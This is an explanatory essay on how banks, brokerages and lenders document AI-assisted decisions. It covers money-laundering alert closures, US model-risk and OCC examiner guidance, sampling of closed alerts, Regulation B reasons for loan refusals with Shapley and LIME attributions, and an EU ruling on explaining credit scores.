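
The bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. It can take another 30 days if it has not identified a suspect. A log with the dates of the alert, the draft and the analyst's comparison would help the bank show when it first detected those facts.

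### What the bank must put on paper

If the bank files a SAR, federal regulations require it to keep a copy and the supporting documentation for five years. For the restaurant, that documentation would include the deposit records, the previous year's figures and the analyst's note. The model's draft recommended closing the alert, so it does not clearly count as support for the report. The bank could file a sound SAR, keep everything the regulation lists and still have no record of the model's recommendation. An auditor would have less freedom to discard such a draft, because auditing standards require the file to address information that conflicts with a significant conclusion.

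Filing does not oblige the bank to open a separate review of the restaurant later. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that firms report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and firms came to treat this as a duty to carry out separate reviews. Under the 2025 answers, a bank can rely on its ordinary monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed to catch such activity.

Under the answer on closed alerts, there is no "requirement or expectation" that a bank document a decision not to file a SAR. FinCEN had encouraged the practice since 2006 without requiring it. If a bank does document the decision, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex investigation may justify more. These answers clarify existing law and do not change it.

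The FAQs respond to an industry complaint. Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley acknowledging that firms had faced an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for decisions not to file. In FinCEN's (2025) announcement, Hurley presented the FAQs as part of an effort to move compliance resources from low-value activity to the most serious threats. An analyst who spends half an hour justifying the closure of an obviously harmless alert has less time for cases like the restaurant.

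### Why a bank might keep its reasons anyway

The argument about cost is strongest for long narratives, and FinCEN's answer allows short ones. A bank closing an alert on a different restaurant could write "consistent with seasonal sales" or "cash deposits $108,000, against $104,000 in the same month last year". The two notes take about the same time to read, but only the second gives a supervisor something to check. A language model can also generate the first without any evidence that sales are seasonal.

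*New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, still calls it prudent to document a decision not to file. The record helps when the software flags the same customer again. An analyst who knows that a colleague closed the last alert because of a catering contract can check whether the contract still exists. Without the reason, she has to start again or assume that her colleague was right.

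The bank may also have to defend the closure. Suppose it had accepted the model's draft and prosecutors later charged the restaurant's owner with laundering money. The legal test is whether the bank had reason to suspect, so the bank could not rely on the analyst's having suspected nothing. The $41,000 figure was in its own systems. A note written at the time could show that she had looked at the figure and had a reasonable explanation for the increase. Without one, she would have to reconstruct her thinking about one alert among thousands.

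Examiners have sometimes demanded such reasons. In an appeal decision published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises national banks, a bank contested criticism of its alert system, which produced a large volume of alerts and false positives. OCC examiners had required the bank to set criteria for alert narratives, including clear and documented support for how it disposed of each alert. The case predates FinCEN's 2025 answers, so a bank can no longer assume that examiners will expect the same. But a bank with thousands of closed alerts and no documented reasons still cannot easily show examiners which closures were sound.

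AI weakens the argument about cost, because a model can write a paragraph for every closed alert almost for free. But a bank could then fill its files with fluent reasons that no analyst had considered. Such text belongs in the log, like the model's paragraph in the tax file. The analyst's own rationale for an ordinary closure doesn't need to be longer than the note about the $104,000.

### The proposed rule on anti-money-laundering programmes

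Firms must also run an anti-money-laundering programme of policies, controls, training and testing. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed changing the rules for these programmes to focus more on whether they work and less on technical compliance. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take certain supervisory or enforcement actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank implemented it. According to the accounting firm BDO, the proposal replaces one from July 2024. FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule.

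One badly reasoned closure would probably not meet that standard, but a fault in the model might. If the model recommended closing the alert on every cash business with the word "seasonal" in its description, the bank could have failed to file many reports for the same reason. To show that the error on the restaurant's alert was isolated, the bank would need to find the other alerts it closed on the same ground, which it could do only if it had recorded the reason for each closure.

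The proposal also encourages new technology. The law firm Pillsbury quotes FinCEN's assurance that institutions which "responsibly experiment" with it will not face additional enforcement risk solely for using it. Because the assurance covers only responsible experimentation, a bank would have a stronger claim to it if it had compared the model's drafts with experienced analysts' decisions and kept the results.

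### The 2026 guidance on model risk

Banks already use many statistical models, and a wrong or misused model can cost them money or lead them to break the law. From 2011, US regulators' main guidance on the risk from such models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. This standard is close to the experienced-auditor test, but it applies to the model rather than to a particular decision.

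On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the earlier principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving".

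Under these boundaries, the guidance does not cover the language model whose recommendation to close the restaurant alert nearly led the analyst to drop it. It could cover the software that flagged the deposits, depending on how that software worked. A fixed rule, such as "five or more cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 in 30 days", would probably fall outside the guidance, while a statistical model that scored the account as unusual would fall within it.

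Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding. The OCC says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also matter to smaller banks with unusually complex models.

Banks still need controls on language models even though the guidance leaves them out. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by a software supplier, points to the next sentence of the guidance, under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance does not cover. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to work out much of the problem themselves. A bank could reasonably choose to apply the old principles to its language model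 by testing it before use, recording its limitations and having someone independent challenge the results.

In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties. The agencies were still only planning the request in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and they do not appear to have published it since. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published. That request mentions agentic AI but concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

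#### Canada's approach

Canada defines a model more broadly. Guideline E-23 comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so a language model that recommends what to do with an alert would seem to fall within it.

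Under E-23, an institution keeps an inventory of its models, rates the risk of each one and manages it from design to retirement. Models rated as higher risk require more work. A Canadian bank would therefore have to list the alert-drafting tool in its inventory and justify the rating, while a US bank can decide whether to list it.

The difference is smaller for a single alert. An inventory entry, like an audit firm's central record, cannot show whether the analyst looked at last year's deposits.

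### What bank examiners may ask

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap in American guidance with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The US government had recently adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. Its overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is (OCC, 2026).

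Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the framework's illustrative scale of four risk tiers. Handling money-laundering alerts is an example in Tier 2, the second highest, along with AI-assisted underwriting. Summarising documents for internal credit memos is in Tier 3. A bank might argue that its alert tool belongs in Tier 3 too because it only drafts text for an analyst, but that would be convincing only if the analyst really made the decision.

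The OCC distinguishes two ways of keeping a person involved. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, someone reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system works independently while someone monitors it and can intervene. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does. The framework warns against reducing their role to "a nominal click".

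For the restaurant alert, the evidence a bank should keep depends heavily on how people and AI divide the review. The table lists four arrangements, from the most human involvement to the least.

| Arrangement | What happens to the alert | Evidence that the oversight worked |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst investigates before seeing the draft | She finds the $41,000, then compares her view with the model's | Her conclusion, saved before the draft appeared |
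| The analyst reviews the draft before anything happens | She reads "seasonal sales" and checks last year | The draft, the figure she checked and her decision |
| The model closes alerts while an analyst monitors it | She sees the closure in a queue and can reopen it | What the queue displayed, how long she had and which closures she reversed |
| The model closes alerts and nobody monitors it | Someone may find the error in a later sample | The model's inputs and output, and the results of the sampling |

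The first arrangement gives some protection against automation bias, but it saves the analyst little time. Most banks would probably prefer the second, but it can also most easily get worse without anyone noticing. If analysts approve 99 of every 100 drafts after a few seconds each, the model may be excellent, or the analysts may barely be reviewing the drafts. The approval rate would be the same either way. One way to find out would be to add some drafts with known errors to the queue, before the bank acts on them, and count how many the analysts catch.

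National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the considerations for banks. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that risk scoring takes account of explainability, meaning whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that meets the bank's legal obligations. For the language model's draft, it is more useful to check whether the account data support the stated reason than whether the draft gives one, which would be enough only on a careless reading of that test.

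The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring also describes a rule, in force since 2 November 2026, that limits when the OCC and the FDIC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal instruction to fix a problem. The agencies must identify an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. The 2023 appeal concerned a matter requiring attention. To demand better alert narratives today, an examiner would probably have to connect the missing reasons to missed reports or to serious financial risk.

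Even if no rule requires a bank to keep a record, examiners can still ask questions that it will have trouble answering without one. Reuters reported in October that the three federal regulators were asking whether banks could clearly track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

The OCC discloses in a footnote that it used AI to prepare the framework itself, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. A reader can learn from this that someone took responsibility for the text, but not what that person checked.

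### Supervision at a brokerage

Suppose the restaurant's owner moves the $108,000 to an account at a brokerage, a firm that buys and sells investments for customers. Brokerages also have to file SARs, and FinCEN's answers on documentation apply to them too. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) also supervises them. FINRA is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerages, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

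FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, whatever technology the firm uses. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 report on regulatory oversight, adds that a firm that relies on generative AI in its supervisory system may consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its procedures.

The report also suggests that firms continually review prompts, responses and outputs to confirm that a tool works as expected. This "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs for errors and bias. FINRA offers these as practices firms may want to consider, though suppliers and consultants can easily present them as requirements. A firm that kept no prompt logs would not break Rule 3110 for that reason alone, but it might struggle to show that it had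 supervised the tool properly.

Binding duties to keep records come from SEC and FINRA rules. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to keep communications relating to their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. FINRA's supervision rules also require evidence when a firm reviews correspondence and internal communications. The evidence must identify the reviewer, the communication, the date and any action the firm took on a significant regulatory issue. Merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

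These duties can cover AI-generated text because of how the firm uses it. If the analyst emails the draft on the restaurant's owner to a colleague, the email is an internal communication about the firm's business. It is less clear whether the prompt she typed into the tool is a communication. If a firm saves prompts only when it is certain that the law requires it to, it will probably lose some that it later needs.

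Logs become more important as the tool does more by itself. FINRA found that its firms most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information. The drafting tool also recommends a decision. An agent might also search the account, look up the customer's other businesses, choose which facts to include and close the alert. FINRA warns that the outcomes of such multi-step tasks can be hard to trace. A supervisor who had only the final draft could not tell whether the agent had looked at the previous year and ignored it or had never looked at it.

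### How many closed alerts a supervisor should check

A supervisor cannot repeat every investigation, so firms check a sample of closed alerts. Berkovic writes in *AML Quality Assurance*, an article for a software supplier, that no regulator publishes a benchmark error rate or a minimum sample size. Each firm has to set its own, and a small sample gives less assurance than one might expect.

Suppose that a bank closes 5,000 alerts a month and that 2% of the closures are wrong, which makes 100 errors. A supervisor picks 50 closures at random. The chance that any one of them is correct is 0.98, so the chance that all 50 are correct is about 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

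0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

There is a 36% chance that she will see no errors at all. In more than one month in three, she would report a perfect sample while 100 bad closures remained in the files. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs a sample of size *n* for which 0.98ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

so she needs 149 closures, almost three times as many.

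A clean sample of 50 closures is weak evidence that the true error rate is below 2%. By the same calculation, if the rate were 5.8%, the supervisor would still have a 5% chance of finding no errors. She does have good reason to think that the rate is not 10%, because she would then have had only about a 0.5% chance of finding none.

These figures assume that she recognises every error she looks at. If she notices only half of them, perhaps because each one comes with a confidently worded explanation, an error rate of 2% looks to her like 1%. The chance that she finds no errors in 50 closures rises to about 61%, and she needs to review 299 closures for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

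Reviewing a sample of closed alerts also cannot reveal alerts that the software failed to raise, so a firm needs separate tests of the software that selects transactions. Berkovic describes a $125 million penalty that FinCEN imposed on UBS Financial Services in August 2026, in a case where a quality-control gap in generating reports led to about two years of missed alerts.

### Why the supervisor needs the reasons

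A bank rarely learns whether a closed alert involved money laundering, because nobody investigates further. A supervisor therefore usually can't judge the closure by its result, as a lender can judge a loan by whether the borrower repaid. She has to judge whether the facts supported closing the alert. If the analyst recorded those facts, the supervisor can check them in a few minutes. Otherwise she has to investigate the account again, possibly with information the analyst did not have.

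A correct result can also hide a bad method. Suppose the model recommends closing alerts on two restaurants because of seasonal sales, and the analyst accepts both drafts without looking at the previous year. One restaurant really is seasonal, but the other is the one with the $41,000. A supervisor who sampled only the first would count it as a correct closure, although the analyst had skipped the same check in both cases. If the note had to include last year's figure, the supervisor could detect the skipped check in either file because the figure would be missing.

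Reasons also make the search for errors more efficient. Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 closures give seasonal sales as the reason, and that these include 40 of the 100 errors. A random sample of 50 from all the closures would contain only two or three seasonal ones on average. Once the analyst has rejected the draft on the restaurant, her supervisor has grounds to check the other seasonal cases. If she checks just 20 of the 250, she has about a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

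She can do this only if the bank stored the reasons in a searchable form. She would also want to know where each one came from. If analysts wrote "seasonal" themselves after checking the accounts, they may need better training. If they copied it from the model, she should compare the prompts and model versions behind the 250 closures. The word might have become common on the day the supplier updated the model, in which case the bank would know which month's closures to reopen first.

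## A refused loan in the United States and the reasons the lender must give

A US lender that refuses someone a loan has to tell that person its reasons, whereas a US bank can close a money-laundering alert without recording why. The lender's duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. Although an auditor can often leave the cause of a model's output unknown, a lender that refuses a loan because of a model's score must work out which factors lowered the score.

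### What Regulation B requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B. The regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can put its reasons for a refusal in the notice, or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has another 30 days to answer. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that she failed to reach the qualifying score or that it followed its internal policies.

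The CFPB also publishes an official commentary on the regulation, and a lender that follows it in good faith is protected from civil liability. Under the version in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, which took effect on 21 July 2026, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the notice must include "age of automobile", even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

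The lender can still give very little detail. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

Many lenders combine a model with human judgement. If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the model but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both the score's factors and the officer's review. A log of the score and the officer's decision would show which of these happened, but the officer also has to record which factors she reviewed.

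A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, usually with up to four factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, that list does not satisfy ECOA. For instance, late payments may have lowered the applicant's credit score, but the lender may have refused her because of her income.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires the lender to keep the application, any other recorded information it used in its evaluation, the notice and the statement of reasons. The period is 25 months for consumer loans and generally 12 months for business loans, or longer if the lender knows it is under investigation. When a computer bases the decision only on data that someone entered from the application, the lender can keep those data and discard the rest of the application.

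The rule does not mention the version of the model or the method used to pick the reasons. A lender could keep everything on the list, retire the model, and a year later have no way to show that the reasons it gave were accurate.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender's failure to understand its own method was no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

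The CFPB based this partly on the purposes of the notice. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal have less room to discriminate. Applicants who learn the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake in the lender's information.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered lenders' use of a checklist of reasons for refusing a loan. The checklist is on one of the sample forms that come with Regulation B, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) that a lender may use the list only if the reasons on it are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal. If a model marks an applicant down because of the university she attended, the lender would be wrong to tick a box about income.

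The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wrote that it would now issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It was also cutting back enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding guidance. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026, and the CFPB has archived its page for the 2023 one.

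The CFPB claimed in the notice that many of its guidance documents went beyond the law, but it did not specifically object to either circular on credit refusals. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the notice does not question the content of any of the 67 documents it withdraws. That is slightly too strong, since the CFPB criticises in a footnote an opinion about fees for account information.

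The duties are in the Act, the regulation and the commentary, all of which remain in force. None of them makes an exception for models that are hard to explain, so the argument of the 2022 circular still seems sound. But a lender that ignores that argument faces less risk from the CFPB than before.

Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes a rule that changed other parts of Regulation B on 21 July 2026. The rule removes the provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, in which a lender's neutral-looking practice produces worse results for a protected group. It also narrows a ban on discouraging applicants and restricts some special lending programmes run for profit.

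The commentary on reasons remains in place after these amendments, and accurate reasons may now matter more to an applicant who suspects discrimination. She can still claim that the lender treated her differently because of her race or sex. Under the Federal Reserve's version of the commentary, such treatment is unlawful if the lender's stated reason was a pretext. She can hardly investigate whether it was a pretext if the lender ticked the wrong box on a form.

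### Massachusetts and Earnest

States can also act. On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts announced a settlement with the student-loan company Earnest Operations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Using its own consumer protection law, the state treated inaccurate notices under ECOA as an unfair practice. Earnest denied the allegations, and because the case settled, no court has decided whether they are true.

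The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the notices allegedly came to give the wrong reasons. Employees who refused an application manually picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational factors, including the average default rate among people who had attended the applicant's university, but some versions of the menu omitted some of these factors. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose a different one.

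Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. According to the state, the model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to determine the reason for the model's refusal "without insight as to why".

Only the last of these failures results from an opaque model. At least at first, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with factors and weights that people had chosen. A reader could have found the university's default rate in it, but an applicant would still have received the wrong reason if the menu of reasons didn't include that rate. A lender therefore has to check every step from the model to the letter.

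### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and card use (the share of their credit card limits they have already borrowed), and the pass mark is 55. An applicant who gets 15 points for each factor scores 30 and is refused. The lender has to decide which factor was the principal reason for refusing her.

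The commentary lets the lender compare her points with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The two named methods can give different results, as these invented figures show.

| | Income | Card use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 15 | 15 | 30 |
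| Average just above the pass mark | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Average for all applicants | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 5 points on income and 21 on card use, so card use is the principal reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 25 on income and 15 on card use, so income is the principal reason. The lender could avoid choosing between them by listing both. But if there were twenty factors and room to list only four, the reasons she sees would depend on the comparison group.

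### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Many newer models account for interactions between factors instead of giving each factor separate points, so high card use may matter much more for someone with a low income. The lender then needs a way to divide the result among the factors, and the most popular methods use the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors.

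For a loan, the factors take the place of the people. The lender starts with a reference applicant and replaces her details with the real applicant's, one factor at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The size of each change can depend on the order, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. For factor *i* among *n* factors, the Shapley value is

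φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is a set of factors that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the score from adding *i* to *S*. The sum runs over every possible *S*.

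Suppose the reference applicant has a good income and low card use and scores 70. A low income alone would lower the score by 10 points, and so would high card use alone, but together they would lower it by 40. The real applicant has both and scores 30.

If the lender changes income first, the score falls from 70 to 60, a loss of 10. If it changes income second, when card use is already high, the score falls from 60 to 30, a loss of 30. Income's share is the average of the two losses, 20 points. Card use also gets 20 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to the 40 points that separate the applicant from the reference.

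Shapley proved that only his method has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, factors that always have the same effect get equal shares, a factor that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares from two separate games can be added together. These are good reasons to use the method once the lender has chosen a reference, but they don't help the lender choose one.

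If the reference applicant already has high card use, and so scores 60, changing card use makes no difference because both applicants have the same value. Changing income lowers the score by 30 points whichever factor is changed first, so the whole difference is attributed to income and none to card use.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Points assigned to income | Points assigned to card use |
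|---|---|---|---|
| Good income, low card use | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Good income, high card use | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Low income, low card use | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The principal reason has changed although the model and the applicant are the same. A lender that used the second reference could give her only her income as the reason. She might conclude that her card debt had not hurt her application, even though reducing it would have raised her score to 60 and got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have altered the outcome, could name either factor.

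The second reference is a plausible choice because its score of 60 is just above the pass mark, and the commentary allows lenders to compare an applicant with people in that range. In practice, a lender would normally average over a group. If 80% of the group had good incomes and high card use, and the rest had low incomes and low card use, income would get 24 points and card use 6. If the proportions were reversed, income would get 6 points and card use 24. A lender that updates its comparison group every year could therefore give two identical applicants different principal reasons without changing its model.

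It is also unclear whether this method satisfies the commentary, which assumes that every factor has its own score. A lender using Shapley values would presumably argue that the results are "substantially similar" to those of a permitted method. But if the model's factors interact strongly, the permitted methods may give no clear result for comparison.

### SHAP, LIME and disagreement

With 30 factors, there are more than a billion sets to try, so lenders rarely calculate the Shapley formula directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values or calculating them efficiently.

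SHAP can treat a factor that is not yet in the set in two ways. It can fill in values from the comparison group regardless of the applicant's other details, which may create implausible people, such as someone with no job and a salary of $90,000. Or it can fill in only values typical of people who share the details already in the set. This avoids implausible people, but it can assign points to a factor the model never uses. If the model scores only card use, and card use is high in one postcode, learning the postcode changes the expected score, so the postcode gets some of the points. Under the commentary, a lender could not list the postcode as a reason, because the reasons must relate only to factors the model actually scored.

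LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), generates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs each through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the versions most like the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves close to this applicant, and the person running LIME has to decide what counts as close.

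Suppose another applicant also scores 30 against a reference of 70. She has a missed payment, a debt that went to a collection agency, and a short credit history. The short history lowers her score by 10 points. Either the missed payment or the collection alone would lower it by 30, but both together also lower it by 30, because the model treats them as signs of the same trouble.

Shapley values assign 15 points each to the missed payment and the collection, and 10 to the short history. An erasure test that resets one factor at a time gives the opposite order. Resetting either the missed payment or the collection changes nothing because the other is still there, so only the short history seems to matter. LIME matches the erasure test if it uses only versions with a single change, and matches the Shapley values if it weights every combination equally.

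These calculations are all correct, but a lender that named only her short history would mislead her, since a longer history would raise her score only to 40, well below the pass mark. She would score 60 and pass without the two debts. The lender can find this out by changing factors in groups as well as one at a time, a sensible check on any method when several factors overlap.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several real data sets, including one of German loan applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. The practitioners they interviewed had no agreed way to resolve such conflicts. A lender could therefore pick whichever method gives the most convenient reasons, so it should choose and document its method before seeing the results.

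### What an attribution cannot show

Even a faithful attribution cannot show whether the decision was right. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's income as $18,000 when it is $81,000. The model gives her a low score, and SHAP correctly assigns most of the lost points to income, but the refusal is wrong because the income figure is wrong. Someone could find the error by comparing the figure with her payslip, and she may ask for that check after reading "income" in the notice.

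It can also be unclear what a factor's share means. *Explainable AI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* (Haufe and colleagues, 2024) argues that popular explanation methods systematically assign importance to features with no statistical connection to what the model predicts, and concludes that the methods are a poor basis for checking a model's quality.

This can happen in lending even if the model is good. Imagine that people who apply through one website overstate their income by $5,000, but are no more likely to default than anyone else. A good model would learn to subtract the excess, so using that website would lower an applicant's score, and SHAP would attribute part of a low score to the website. That would correctly describe the model, but a compliance officer would be wrong to take it as evidence that the website attracts bad borrowers or that the model is faulty.

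Regulation B only requires the notice to list the factors that the model used. To judge whether the model is sound or fair, a lender needs other evidence, such as how often approved borrowers with similar scores defaulted.

### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should use models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterward. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original model in every case, it could replace that model. An explanation that is right for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and neither the applicants nor the lender can easily tell which cases it gets wrong.

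The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better. Even a small improvement can matter to a large lender. If a complex model reduces defaults from 4% to 3.9% on 100,000 loans a year, and each default costs the lender $5,000, the lender avoids 100 defaults and saves $500,000 a year. Better predictions can also help applicants whom a cruder model would refuse by mistake, and they might reasonably prefer a loan to a better explanation of a refusal.

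Rudin answers that the gap in accuracy is often very small or absent for data in tables with meaningful columns, which is what most lenders have. Her group tested this on home-equity credit data that the scoring company FICO released for a competition in 2018, and reported that its readable model was as accurate as neural networks. The group had an interest in that result, but others have found something similar. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The readable models were generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each factor and add up the results.

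A particular lender might still lose something by using a simpler model. An average across twenty data sets can hide a real loss on one of them, and a lender with millions of past loans may have enough data for a complex model to find patterns that a simpler one misses. But the evidence makes it unreasonable to assume a large loss without checking. A lender can build both kinds of model on its own data and compare them. If the gap is negligible, it has little reason to accept the risk of sending inaccurate notices.

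Interpretable models still leave some difficulties with reasons. The model with income and card use has only four possible results: 70, 60, 60 and 30. Anyone could read it, yet there is no single correct way to divide the 40 points between income and card use. The lender knows what an interpretable model does but still has to choose a comparison. It can see more easily when that choice would hide something the applicant needs to know.

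Under its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, though the document does not define the term. It must also be able to validate each reason on every individual notice. It must keep records of its decisions for four years, compared with 25 months under Regulation B. For each application, it must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, and the outcome. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their parameters, training data, and dates of use.

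With these records, someone could run an old application through the model again and confirm the score. Confirming the reasons would also require the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, none of which the settlement lists separately. The lender would need to store the group only once for each version of the model, provided every notice identified the version used.

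## A European ruling on the right to an explanation of a credit score

If a company in the European Union turns someone down because of an automated credit score, that person can use the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to find out how the score was produced. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and, if it makes certain automated decisions about them, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

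Article 22 defines those decisions as fully automated ones with legal or similarly serious effects. A company can make them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, and can also give their own view and contest the decision.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether these articles together create a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its introduction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the argument that recitals are not binding, and Selbst and Powles's 2017 reply that the rights in combination require an explanation in practice. The EU's highest court took up the question in a case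 about a €10-a-month phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment to her. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

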